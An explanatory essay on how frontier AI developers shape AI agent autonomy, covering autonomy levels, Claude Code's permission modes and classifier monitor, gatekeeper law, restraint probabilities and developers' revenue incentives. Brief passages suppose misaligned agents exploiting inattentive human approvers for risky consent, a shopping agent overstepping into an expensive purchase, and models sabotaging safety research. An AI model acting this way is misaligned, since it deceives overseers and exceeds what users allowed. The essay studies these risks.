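# Frontier AI developers as promoters or restrainers of agent autonomy

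## What agent autonomy is and who sets it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best known. California law imposes some duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A few years ago the public used their models almost only as chatbots, to answer questions. Since late 2024 these companies, and many firms that build on their models, have also sold AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal using tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending email or buying things.

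An agent's autonomy is how far it acts without human direction or approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes agents from chatbots by the loop they work in. An agent plans, acts, checks the result, adjusts and repeats these steps until the task is finished or it needs a person. Anthropic's example is an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. It reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. Then the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent has no information about the cap. It may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, or it may fetch it without asking and carry on. The agent acts with more autonomy in the second case.

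*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Some people infer that the companies behind these models could limit how much agents do without human approval. Whether they could depends on which decisions make an agent more or less autonomous, and who makes them.

### Autonomy and capability

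In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. In a thought experiment, they describe five agents with the same model, tools, computer and user request, which is for help understanding generative AI's effect on the American economy. The five differ only in what the user does while the agent works. Since all five use the same model, the model's capability does not determine how autonomous an agent is.

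They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly the range of things an agent can do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps checking with its user has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

Autonomy is easier to separate from capability when a company is lowering it, which is the case that matters for holding agents back. A company can make a capable agent stop and ask, but it cannot make a weak agent good at hard work by removing the questions. Feng and colleagues claim only that a weak agent can run alone on simple, well-scoped tasks. Their proposal for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. Testers would first run the agent alone, then add help from a user in stages until it reached a set score, and assign a level based on how much help it needed.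 This would show how much autonomy the agent can handle on those tasks, which may be more than its maker has chosen to give it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, meaning a model in a particular product with a particular user, rather than of the model alone. Within the same product, an agent has more autonomy with a user who has turned off approval prompts than with one who reads every proposed change.

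### The five levels

Feng and colleagues name each level of autonomy after the user's role. An example task is booking a train and a hotel for a wedding in another city.

| Level | Role of the user | The wedding trip |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The traveller plans the trip and looks up the trains. The agent compares fares or suggests a search on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work. The agent looks for hotels while the traveller picks a train, and the traveller can take over the agent's part at any moment. |
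| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and searches. Along the way it asks which matters more, a low price or a short walk to the church. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent picks the train and the hotel. It comes back only for a password, or for a yes before it pays. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent books everything. The traveller can read the log and can switch the agent off, but has no other say. |

At L3, the user is a consultant who answers the agent's open questions and can change the direction of the work, while at L4 the user is an approver who can only accept or refuse a finished choice. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers stop reading what they approve, and that an agent whose objective conflicts with the user's could exploit this to get consent for risky actions. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as a sealed test environment, or material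 so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

Products rarely have a single level of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues rate ordinary chat at L1, while a "deep research" function in the same product can range from L3 to L5. On many business platforms, the level differs between setup and use. An employee sets up the agent by hand, with a little AI assistance, and then an incoming email or a database change triggers it with nobody present.

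### Where autonomy is set

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), a white paper published by OpenAI, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy what is needed to make a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Several parties could have prevented this. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that built the assistant could have required the user's approval for purchases. The user could have chosen not to delegate the shopping, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

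Apart from the airline, control over an agent's autonomy lies in five places, beginning with the model's training. Anthropic puts Claude into ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. In a white paper, Shavit and colleagues suggest giving models common-sense assumptions for the gaps in a request, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". These habits remain when other firms build the model into their products. But they are only tendencies, and Shavit and colleagues concede that a developer cannot guarantee to those firms how a model will behave.

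A product default is the setting a product has until the user changes it, such as whether each action needs approval. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex edits files and runs routine commands inside the user's project folder. A stricter setting limits it to reading files unless the user approves more, and a looser one removes the restrictions.

Developers also influence agent autonomy through the terms on which they give access to their models. Outside firms mostly reach a frontier model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer decides who may connect, to which model and under what conditions, and can also restrict particular features. Anthropic, for instance, allows the most hands-off of the ordinary modes in its coding agent only on certain newer models, and can switch that mode off from its own servers. It can see much less of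 what other firms' agents do. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's session, and that it cannot observe whether a customer's staff check the work afterwards.

A downstream builder, meaning a company or person who makes an agent on top of another firm's model, has a lot of freedom within those terms. The builder writes the instructions and guardrails around the model, which engineers call the harness. A harness for the expenses agent might require it to flag anything over $100, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Builders make very different choices. HubSpot, which sells business software, runs its Breeze agents only on OpenAI's models and requires approval of their actions by default, although agents that start automatically can act without it. Comet, a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent, works on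 its own once the user has sent a request, and Staufer and colleagues found that users could not easily intervene until it had finished.

The user's own settings come last. In Claude's apps, a user can allow an action every time, require approval for it, or block it. For example, the agent may be free to read a calendar but have to ask before sending an invitation. At work, an administrator can remove the more autonomous options for the whole organisation.

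### One coding agent, three arrangements

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers much of the autonomy scale by itself. Suppose a programmer wants it to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page.

The programmer can have the agent ask before every edit. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode the agent reads files freely but stops before most actions that change a file, run a command or reach the network. The programmer approves the proposed repair, then gives a second approval before the agent runs a test. Feng and colleagues count an agent that must consult its user before each action as one with low autonomy. This setup therefore falls below L4, even though she is approving actions, because she is following the work step by step.

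She can also have it ask only before riskier steps, using one of two modes. The first allows edits and common file commands inside the project folder and asks her about most other actions. The second, auto mode, leaves most of these decisions to a second AI model, the classifier, which reviews actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what she asked for. The agent prompts her if the classifier keeps blocking actions or if she has written a rule that requires a prompt. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety.

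When Anthropic launched auto mode, Claude Code by default required approval for every file write and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described that default as safe but unsuited to anyone who wanted to start a large task and walk away. Anthropic now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor. The programmer can return to Manual mode with a keystroke.

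Or she can have the work done overnight. Anthropic offers scheduled tasks, which run on its computers even while the user's laptop is closed. One suggested use is a job that goes through newly reported issues every weeknight, labels them, assigns each to a colleague and posts a summary for the morning. For the checkout page, the programmer would write the instruction once and pick a time. The agent would put its repair on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code, for her to review the next day. She does not choose a permission mode for such a task, and a new run normally starts in auto mode. The agent can use and make changes in every outside service connected to her account, except those she removed when setting up the task. Some actions still bring up a prompt, and the run then waits until she opens it and answers. If no prompts come up, her role is close to that of an observer.

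All three cases can use the same model, but they differ in which steps wait for a person and whether that person is awake.

### Why autonomy matters for safety

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as people give an agent more control. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, gathered claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the claims under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how the benefits and risks under each value change as agents gain more control.

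Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's errors can compound. A reader may catch a factual mistake in a model's answer, but an agent that makes one at the second of ten steps builds the other eight on it. Access adds to the risk, since an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop could also drain the account. Steps that look harmless individually can also combine into something harmful that nobody was asked to approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

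This analysis rests on reasoning rather than a count of accidents, so it supports the direction of the trend better than its steepness. The paper defines a "fully autonomous" system as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, while L5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues means that the user has no say. A coding agent in Manual mode writes and runs new code, but a person approves the steps, so the two scales can rank it quite differently.

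The main benefit claimed for autonomy is that it saves people time and lets them do more. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, software that classifies scans makes a radiologist slightly faster, but an agent that also wrote the reports and asked patients routine follow-up questions could leave the radiologist time for many more patients. Mitchell and colleagues accept that efficiency can grow with autonomy if the system is accurate, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy.

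Much of the disagreement is about how effective human approval is as a safeguard. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts. It sells agents and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but Shavit and colleagues had raised the same problem in 2023, and Feng and colleagues fear it at L4. An agent that asks for approval forty times an hour may be no safer than one that asks only twice, before making a payment and before deleting something. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how firmly a company restrains its agents.

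## The chokepoint argument and the premise about motive

The inference that frontier developers will hold agents back rests on four premises:

1. Few companies supply the models that agents need.
2. Those companies can refuse access to their models or set conditions on it.
3. The substitutes are clearly worse.
4. The companies want restraint, which means offering less autonomy than they technically could, or offering it later or under tighter conditions.

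The conclusion is that these companies will restrain the autonomy of agents.

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that most users must pass through and that few firms control. A gatekeeper is a firm that controls a chokepoint and can refuse access or set conditions on it. If the premises about supply, access and substitutes are true, frontier developers are gatekeepers and are able to restrain agents' autonomy. But those premises could all be true even if every developer wanted agents to run unsupervised, so only the premise about motive gives a reason to expect restraint.

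A developer that controls access to an agent has a lot of influence over how much autonomy the agent gets, but that control doesn't show whether the developer will restrict autonomy or promote it. Anthropic, for example, can switch off Claude Code's auto mode remotely, and it has also made that mode a default.

Versions of the argument are common among people who want AI development to slow down. Some of them would like one company to have a clear lead, or the leading companies to cooperate closely, because a company without close rivals could be more cautious. The careful version also requires the leader to care about safety, and it is a mistake to drop that condition and treat the small number of suppliers as reassuring in itself. Developers also describe themselves as responsible for what customers do with their models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*,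 a notice from August 2026, refers to "a new level of accountability" for ensuring that customers use Astra, then its forthcoming model, within OpenAI's terms.

### What the companies are able to do

The evidence for the premise about supply is good, since few agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues run on anything but GPT, Claude or Gemini. But the companies behind these models compete, so a builder refused by one can go to the other two. The three companies therefore control the chokepoint together, and one controls it alone only for jobs at which its model is clearly better than the others.

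A developer can refuse access more easily than it can set conditions on it. It can cut off an agent builder's API access whenever the contract allows, which takes the agent off the market or moves it to another model. To keep the agent available but make it less autonomous, the developer would have to set a condition, such as requiring the user's approval before every payment, and then check that the builder complied. Anthropic, for example, sees too little of what other firms' agents do to check this well, so an approval rule would depend heavily on trusting the builder. Training is more reliable in one respect, because it doesn't require the builder's cooperation.

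How good a substitute model has to be depends on the job. To sort incoming email, a builder could use a cheaper model, or one with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without asking the company that trained it. For an overnight repair to a large body of code, the difference between the best model and the next best may decide whether the product works at all. Frontier developers therefore have the most control over agents that do the hardest work. Even that control weakens as cheaper models improve, so their restraint may only delay the use of agents for a particular task.

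App makers have some power of their own. In *The Power of Defaults*, Palazzolo describes app makers such as Cursor, which sells an AI-powered code editor, as suffering because OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly held their prices steady. But she also reports that these app makers have more influence than before, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are courting them. A developer that insisted on more approval steps than its competitors could lose these customers.

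### Whether the companies want restraint

Critics of the premise about motive urge people to treat frontier developers as ordinary corporations. They argue that only large technology companies and very large investors can pay to train a frontier model. Those backers expect a return and have little reason to keep funding a company that might shelve a finished product on grounds of conscience. If one developer held back, they could move their money and computing power to a less scrupulous one. On this account, a company that stays at the frontier behaves like a profit maximiser whatever its founders believed.

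The critics' favourite example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board, which had formal control of the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and he was back at OpenAI within a week. The critics expect voluntary safety policies to fail similarly once they become expensive, because no outsider can enforce them, and would rather rely on legislation. They also regard the companies' work on public policy as lobbying.

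One reply is that care and profit overlap, since a company whose agent empties a customer's bank account will lose business and attract regulators. Another is that large, established companies can afford some choices that reduce their profits. Apple, for example, could probably keep its promise to become carbon neutral by 2030 without losing its place in the market. Many of the people who run and staff the AI companies also worried about the technology before there was much money in it. And investors have backed companies with unusual structures. OpenAI raised money while it capped its investors' returns, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

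These replies count against the claim that only pure profit maximisers can survive at the frontier. They are weaker evidence that restraint is likely, and OpenAI later dropped its profit cap. Corporate form is also poor evidence about any particular product decision, because a public benefit corporation may still ship whatever its directors judge useful.

Both sides of this dispute mostly argue about safety, but a company can want safety without wanting to limit agents' autonomy. Managers who fear accidents and believe that users approve most prompts without reading them might conclude that a second AI model should check the agent's actions and that users should see fewer prompts. Anthropic's auto mode follows this pattern, adding a safeguard while raising the agent's autonomy. Evidence that a developer is conscientious therefore only partly supports the premise about motive, which needs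 separate evidence that the developer has chosen to offer less autonomy than it could.

### Kraakman's gatekeepers

Since at least the 1980s, legal scholars have studied the gap between being able to prevent something and wanting to. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to stop it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Gatekeeper liability, as he called it, falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can stop a fraudulent sale of shares by refusing to sign the company's accounts, if investors will not buy without the signature.

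Kraakman held that the strategy works only if gatekeepers can and will reliably prevent misconduct, regardless of what wrongdoers prefer or what alternatives the market offers them. These conditions match the parts of the chokepoint argument. The gatekeeper's ability corresponds to control over supply and access, the market's alternatives to substitutes, and the gatekeeper's willingness to motive. In his theory, the threat of liability is meant to supply the motive because a gatekeeper's position does not.

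*Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a later survey, describes the same pattern between employers and employees. When an employee can cause far more harm than he could ever pay for, the threat of a lawsuit gives him too little reason to be careful, since he cannot lose more than he has. If the employer is not liable either, it has no incentive to urge more care, however easily it could supervise him.

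Gilson (1990) considered lawyers as gatekeepers against strategic litigation (lawsuits that clients bring for tactical advantage). He asked separately whether lawyers will want this role and whether clients will let them play it. The second question also applies to AI, because a frontier developer that sincerely wanted its customers' agents to check in more often would still need customers to tolerate it.

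Financial incentives make both of Gilson's questions harder to answer. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. Similarly, a developer that sells access to its models earns its money from the builders whose agents it would have to limit.

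*Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*, an article on certifiers, intermediaries who vouch for a product's quality to its buyers, offers a more hopeful view. It argues that in many situations contracts alone should give certifiers enough incentive to screen products accurately, though it accepts that markets may fail. A certifier will soon have little to sell if its approval means nothing. Frontier developers face some of this pressure, because businesses do not want agents that delete their records. But a developer mainly sells the work its model does, and its judgement about which uses are wise is at most a small part of the product, so the incentive is likely to be weaker for a developer than for a certifier.

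The comparison with accountants fails in two ways. First, autonomy is not misconduct, and a builder who wants an agent to run overnight has usually done nothing wrong. Second, frontier developers are not always third parties. OpenAI is roughly a third party, like the accountant, when HubSpot builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, but when OpenAI sells Codex, it is the maker and main beneficiary, and no other company can block the agent by refusing to supply the model. A developer could be strict with builders and lenient with itself, and might profit from doing so, since strict terms would handicap the products that compete with its own.

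Law could supply some of the motive that developers lack. *The New Gatekeepers*, for instance, describes mandates under which firms must reserve the right to inspect third parties and must pressure or punish those who break the rules.

### Rivals, layers and the chance of restraint

Simple arithmetic can show the effect of market structure. Suppose each company decides independently whether to restrain agents, and does so with probability *p* = 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration.

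If three rival suppliers have equally good models, a builder rejected by two can go to the third, so restraint holds only if all three choose it. When each chooses it independently with probability *p* = 0.3, the chance that all three do is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or less than 3%. With a single supplier, the chance is 0.3. Merging the three rivals makes restraint about eleven times as likely, but it cannot raise the chance above *p*.

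Now suppose an agent depends on three companies. One trains the model, another runs the data centres, and a third controls the operating system on which the agent works. None has a rival, and each independently has a 0.3 chance of refusing to let the agent operate unrestrained. The chance that all three allow it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.343 = 0.657. If the three merge into one company that makes a single decision, the chance of refusal drops to 0.3.

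In general, with *m* layers and *n* equally good rivals in each, the chance of restraint is 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ. For *p* = 0.3 this gives:

| | One company in each layer | Three rivals in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.300 | 0.027 |
| Three layers | 0.657 | 0.079 |

With three layers and three rivals in each, a layer blocks the agent only if all three of its rivals restrain it. This is so unlikely that the chance of at least one layer blocking the agent is no more than about 8%.

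Some advocates of slower AI development have reached the same ranking without calculating probabilities. They favour horizontal integration, in which rivals at one stage merge or cooperate, and oppose vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages. In their ideal case, five different companies make the chips, make the operating systems, collect the training data, train the base models and adapt them to particular uses. Any of the five could become alarmed and slow development, and the others could not turn to a competitor. With *p* = 0.3, the chance that at least one of the five slows development is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

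That number is too high because the formula gives each company in the chain a full veto. The advocates themselves say that no single company could stop progress completely, only make it harder, because there is more than one way to improve an AI system. Companies at the stages that are hardest to avoid also tend to earn the most profit. The companies with the most power to restrain may therefore have the most to lose by doing so, and their *p* may then be lower than everyone else's.

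Competition law generally encourages the opposite, since authorities are more suspicious of mergers between rivals than of mergers between a supplier and its customer. The likely result is a few vertically integrated rivals, the arrangement with the lowest figure in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic have already partly integrated by selling coding agents that run on their own models.

Layers also help only if each company can tell what it is letting through. Tuch warns that when several gatekeepers work on one transaction, gaps and overlaps may appear between them, and they may not suspect wrongdoing unless they pool what they know. A company that runs data centres can measure how much computing an agent uses, but it may not know whether the agent asked before it paid for something. If each of the three companies notices a worrying agent only half the time, the chance that any given company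 steps in falls to 0.15, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85³, or about 0.39. The chance for a merged company that saw everything would be 0.3, so separate layers lose most of their advantage.

The assumption of independence is doubtful as well. Frontier developers read the same news, compete for the same customers and face many of the same laws. If their motives matched perfectly, they would all make the same decision, and the chance of restraint would be 0.3 under every arrangement. Partial correlation gives results in between, making restraint more likely when every developer has to agree to it and less likely when one is enough. Suppose *p* is 0.5 in years when the public is alarmed about AI and 0.1 in calm years, and half of all years are of each kind, so the average is still 0.3. The average probability that three rivals all restrain then rises from 0.027 to 0.063, while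 the probability that at least one of three layers restrains falls from 0.657 to 0.573.

Rivals' motives could also diverge. When one company holds back, the others can win its disappointed customers, which may make restraint more expensive for them. If one company restrains with probability 0.3, a second then joins it with probability 0.2, and a third joins both with probability 0.1, the chance that all three hold back is 0.006. But a respected competitor's example might make restraint easier to defend to investors. If that raised the second and third companies' probabilities to 0.6 and 0.8, the chance would be 0.144.

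All of these results depend heavily on *p*. If *p* is zero, the probability of restraint is zero under every arrangement. If *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability that three independent rivals all restrain is 0.343, which is higher than the 0.3 for a merged company at the old value. The calculation also assumes that a merged company is as willing to restrain as its parts were, though losing its competitors might change that.

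### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute in 2026 shows how a developer can use its control over access to its models for reasons unrelated to autonomy. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It would not provide Astra to Cursor at all. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* noted three days later that the timing could still change.

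OpenAI said its agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, citing the conduct of two companies SpaceX now owns. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, his AI company, had violated OpenAI's terms. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treated the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Altman.

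OpenAI wrote in the notice that it typically uses custom contracts with large partners to ensure compliance and "safety at scale", and it mentioned its accountability for how people use Astra. But it did not complain about how much Cursor's agent does without approval. One test of whether a cutoff is restraint is whether the builder could have avoided it by making its agent less autonomous. Nothing in the notice suggests that Cursor could have saved the contract by offering to have its agent ask before every command, since the stated problem was the new owner.

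Writers on digital platforms use "gatekeeper" in a sense that fits this case better than Kraakman's. *A Genealogy of Digital Platform Regulation* (2023) applies the word to a few companies that use their control of data and infrastructure to keep users and competitors dependent on them. Regulators worry about these companies themselves, whereas Kraakman's gatekeeper protects outsiders from a client's misconduct. Both kinds of gatekeeper can refuse, so a refusal alone does not show which kind a company is.

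The case is good evidence that the power exists. OpenAI could decide to withdraw its models from a prominent customer it had worked with for nearly four years, and could withhold a new model from the start. European law would not have helped Cursor much. The EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, but not those whose provider drops them, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

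The power also had limits. OpenAI needed a contract clause to cancel, and it gave about two and a half months' notice. Constantin thinks OpenAI's leverage is weaker than it looks, because Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had jointly released Grok 4.5 in July, and it was already available on every Cursor plan. Users who preferred OpenAI's models could switch to Codex, which also does routine work without asking. Even a complete cutoff could therefore leave coding agents just as autonomous as before.

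## Why selling autonomy pays, and what pulls the other way

Frontier developers earn more when agents do more work, and an agent that waits for a person's approval at every step gets less work done. That gives these companies a commercial reason to give agents more autonomy. They also have commercial reasons for caution, including lawsuits, nervous customers and a shortage of computing power.

Much of the public evidence about revenue from agents comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its initial public offering. The filing's figures deserve more trust than those in a product announcement, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. Its warnings deserve somewhat less weight, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

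### How developers charge for agents

Anthropic earns most of its money from usage charges. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that business customers who pay by consumption supplied about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80%. These customers pay for each token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, that the model reads or writes.

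Long tasks use far more tokens than single answers, because an agent normally rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the developer charges $10 per million tokens. A task of 10 steps then costs $1.10, and a task of 100 steps costs $101. If the developer takes 90% off the price of text the model has already read, the bills fall to $0.29 and $11.90, but the longer task still costs about forty times as much. Many agents shorten their records as they go, so real bills rise less steeply. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, describes the same pattern among Anthropic's customers, who are deploying more agents to complete more steps and so pay for more tokens per task.

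Autonomy increases a developer's revenue because people have limited attention and can run more agents when each needs less checking. The developer earns the same from each step whether or not the user approved it. A programmer who spends 20 minutes checking each hour of an agent's work can keep three agents busy. If she needs only five minutes per hour, she can keep twelve busy, and her employer's bill is about four times as large.

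Competition discourages developers from stretching out tasks, even though they might earn more in usage charges by doing so. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Customers must then run about 1.67 times as many tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue from them. As tasks get cheaper, developers depend more on customers handing over more of them, which is easier when the tasks need little supervision.

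Under a flat subscription, by contrast, every extra hour of agent work costs the developer money, so developers have a reason to put the agents that use the most computing power in their more expensive plans. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project and continue while the user is away. On the web and on phones, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers got it first, and Plus and Business subscribers got it a few days later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, stayed exclusive to Pro for longer, from September until 2 December. People therefore pay extra for unsupervised work, at least until the cheaper plan includes it. Rolfes expects usage charges to replace Claude's subscriptions.

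Developers also hope to sell work rather than software, which would let them compete for money that employers now spend on wages. Anthropic's prospectus puts the economic value that knowledge workers generate at more than $40 trillion a year. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that this figure is not the revenue available to AI companies. Anthropic still earns little from each office worker. Rijo reports that people who use Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average.

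The less supervision an agent needs, the more it can save in wages. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test by the journalist Casey Newton, who estimated that his Dot did about two hours of work for roughly 15 minutes of his own effort. If Newton's time is worth $60 an hour, he saved $105. If he had needed 90 minutes in total to approve its steps, he would have saved $30, and OpenAI could have charged him much less. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly bill by usage or by the month, so they don't charge directly for the wages saved, but those savings limit how much they can charge.

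Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company will instead fund Muse, its free consumer agent, by taking a cut of transactions. Suppose Muse finds 100 things to buy at $50 each and Meta's cut is 2%. If the agent buys them all without asking, Meta receives $100. If it asks first and users reject 30 of the purchases, Meta receives $70. Asking for approval costs Meta money only when it stops a purchase, and some of the rejected purchases might have been refunded anyway. The commission could also affect what the agent chooses. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of the economics of such systems, mentions that shopping agents could be systematically biased toward certain marketplaces. A company that earns commission from only some sellers would have little reason to correct that bias.

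Advertising gives developers a weaker reason to promote autonomy, because no one is there to see advertisements when an agent works overnight. OpenAI uses advertising to support free access to ChatGPT. Anthropic has no advertising business (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so it depends more on how much work its models do.

### Agents in the developers' own research

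Frontier developers are heavy users of their own agents. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a September post by OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. If an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, each researcher has nearly 25 hours of agent work to oversee in an eight-hour day, and even one who did nothing else could spend only about 19 minutes on each hour of it. At that ratio, people cannot follow most of the work as it happens. Friar writes that people still set research priorities and judge results, which is much looser control than approving steps. The figure measures effort, not output, so it does not show how much faster the research goes.

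Better models bring in more customers, and the developer can use those models to build the next ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this loop as the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus. He also thinks the company is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it can't make the loop work. If he is right, a developer that required approval for most of its research agents' actions would expect slower research now and weaker products later.

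*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company also warns that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intend, could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into future models, but it has continued to give the models more of this work.

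### The revenue and the bills it must cover

Claude Code has the best-documented sales of any agent. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, a page for investors. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research note from the second quarter, also gives $2.5 billion and puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%. Those figures are old for a company growing this fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about $81 billion across all its products by 31 October. That is about 0.2% of the $40 trillion in Anthropic's prospectus.

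OpenAI discloses less. Friar's post gives more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses, but no dollar revenue for the company or for Codex. She writes that OpenAI's business model lets it earn revenue as use grows, and that subscriptions and usage-based products let customers spend more as they find more value. People on individual plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month.

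Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its revenue. It has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, more than its current annual revenue run rate. According to Lorica, Anthropic took in $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the June quarter. To keep that ratio on $70.7 billion of spending, it would need about $147 billion in revenue over those 12 months.

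Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. Herrera and Kahn report that many of the contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic says in the prospectus that to generate the cash for its own commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." The company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend.

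Some of Anthropic's computing contracts are take-or-pay, so it owes the money even if the machines sit idle. Once it has paid for a machine, an extra hour of agent work on it costs little more than the electricity, and possibly nothing, so almost everything the customer pays is gain. An agent that waits until morning for an approval leaves some of that capacity unsold. The pressure to recover large investments predates these contracts. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, written before OpenAI released its first agent in January 2025, described developers as promoting agents because they had to show returns on multibillion-dollar investments.

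### A simple model of a firm's choice

In the same article, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes "a real conflict of interest" between making money and protecting the public. A small model can show when that conflict leads a firm to choose too much autonomy. The model is illustrative, and nobody has measured its numbers.

Let *a* be the autonomy a firm gives its agent, from 0 to 1. Society's benefit is 100*a* and the harm is 100*a*². Harm grows slowly at first, then faster than the benefit. This assumes that users first hand over easy steps they can undo, and only later payments and deletions. The net benefit, 100*a* − 100*a*², peaks at 25 when *a* = 0.5 and falls to 0 when *a* = 1.

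The firm captures a share *s* of the benefit and bears a share *λ* of the harm. Its profit is 100*sa* − 100*λa*², which is greatest at *a* = *s*/(2*λ*), or at *a* = 1 if *s*/(2*λ*) is more than 1.

| Share of benefit captured (*s*) | Share of harm borne (*λ*) | Autonomy chosen (*a*) | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.5 or less | 1 | 0 |
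| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 18.75 |

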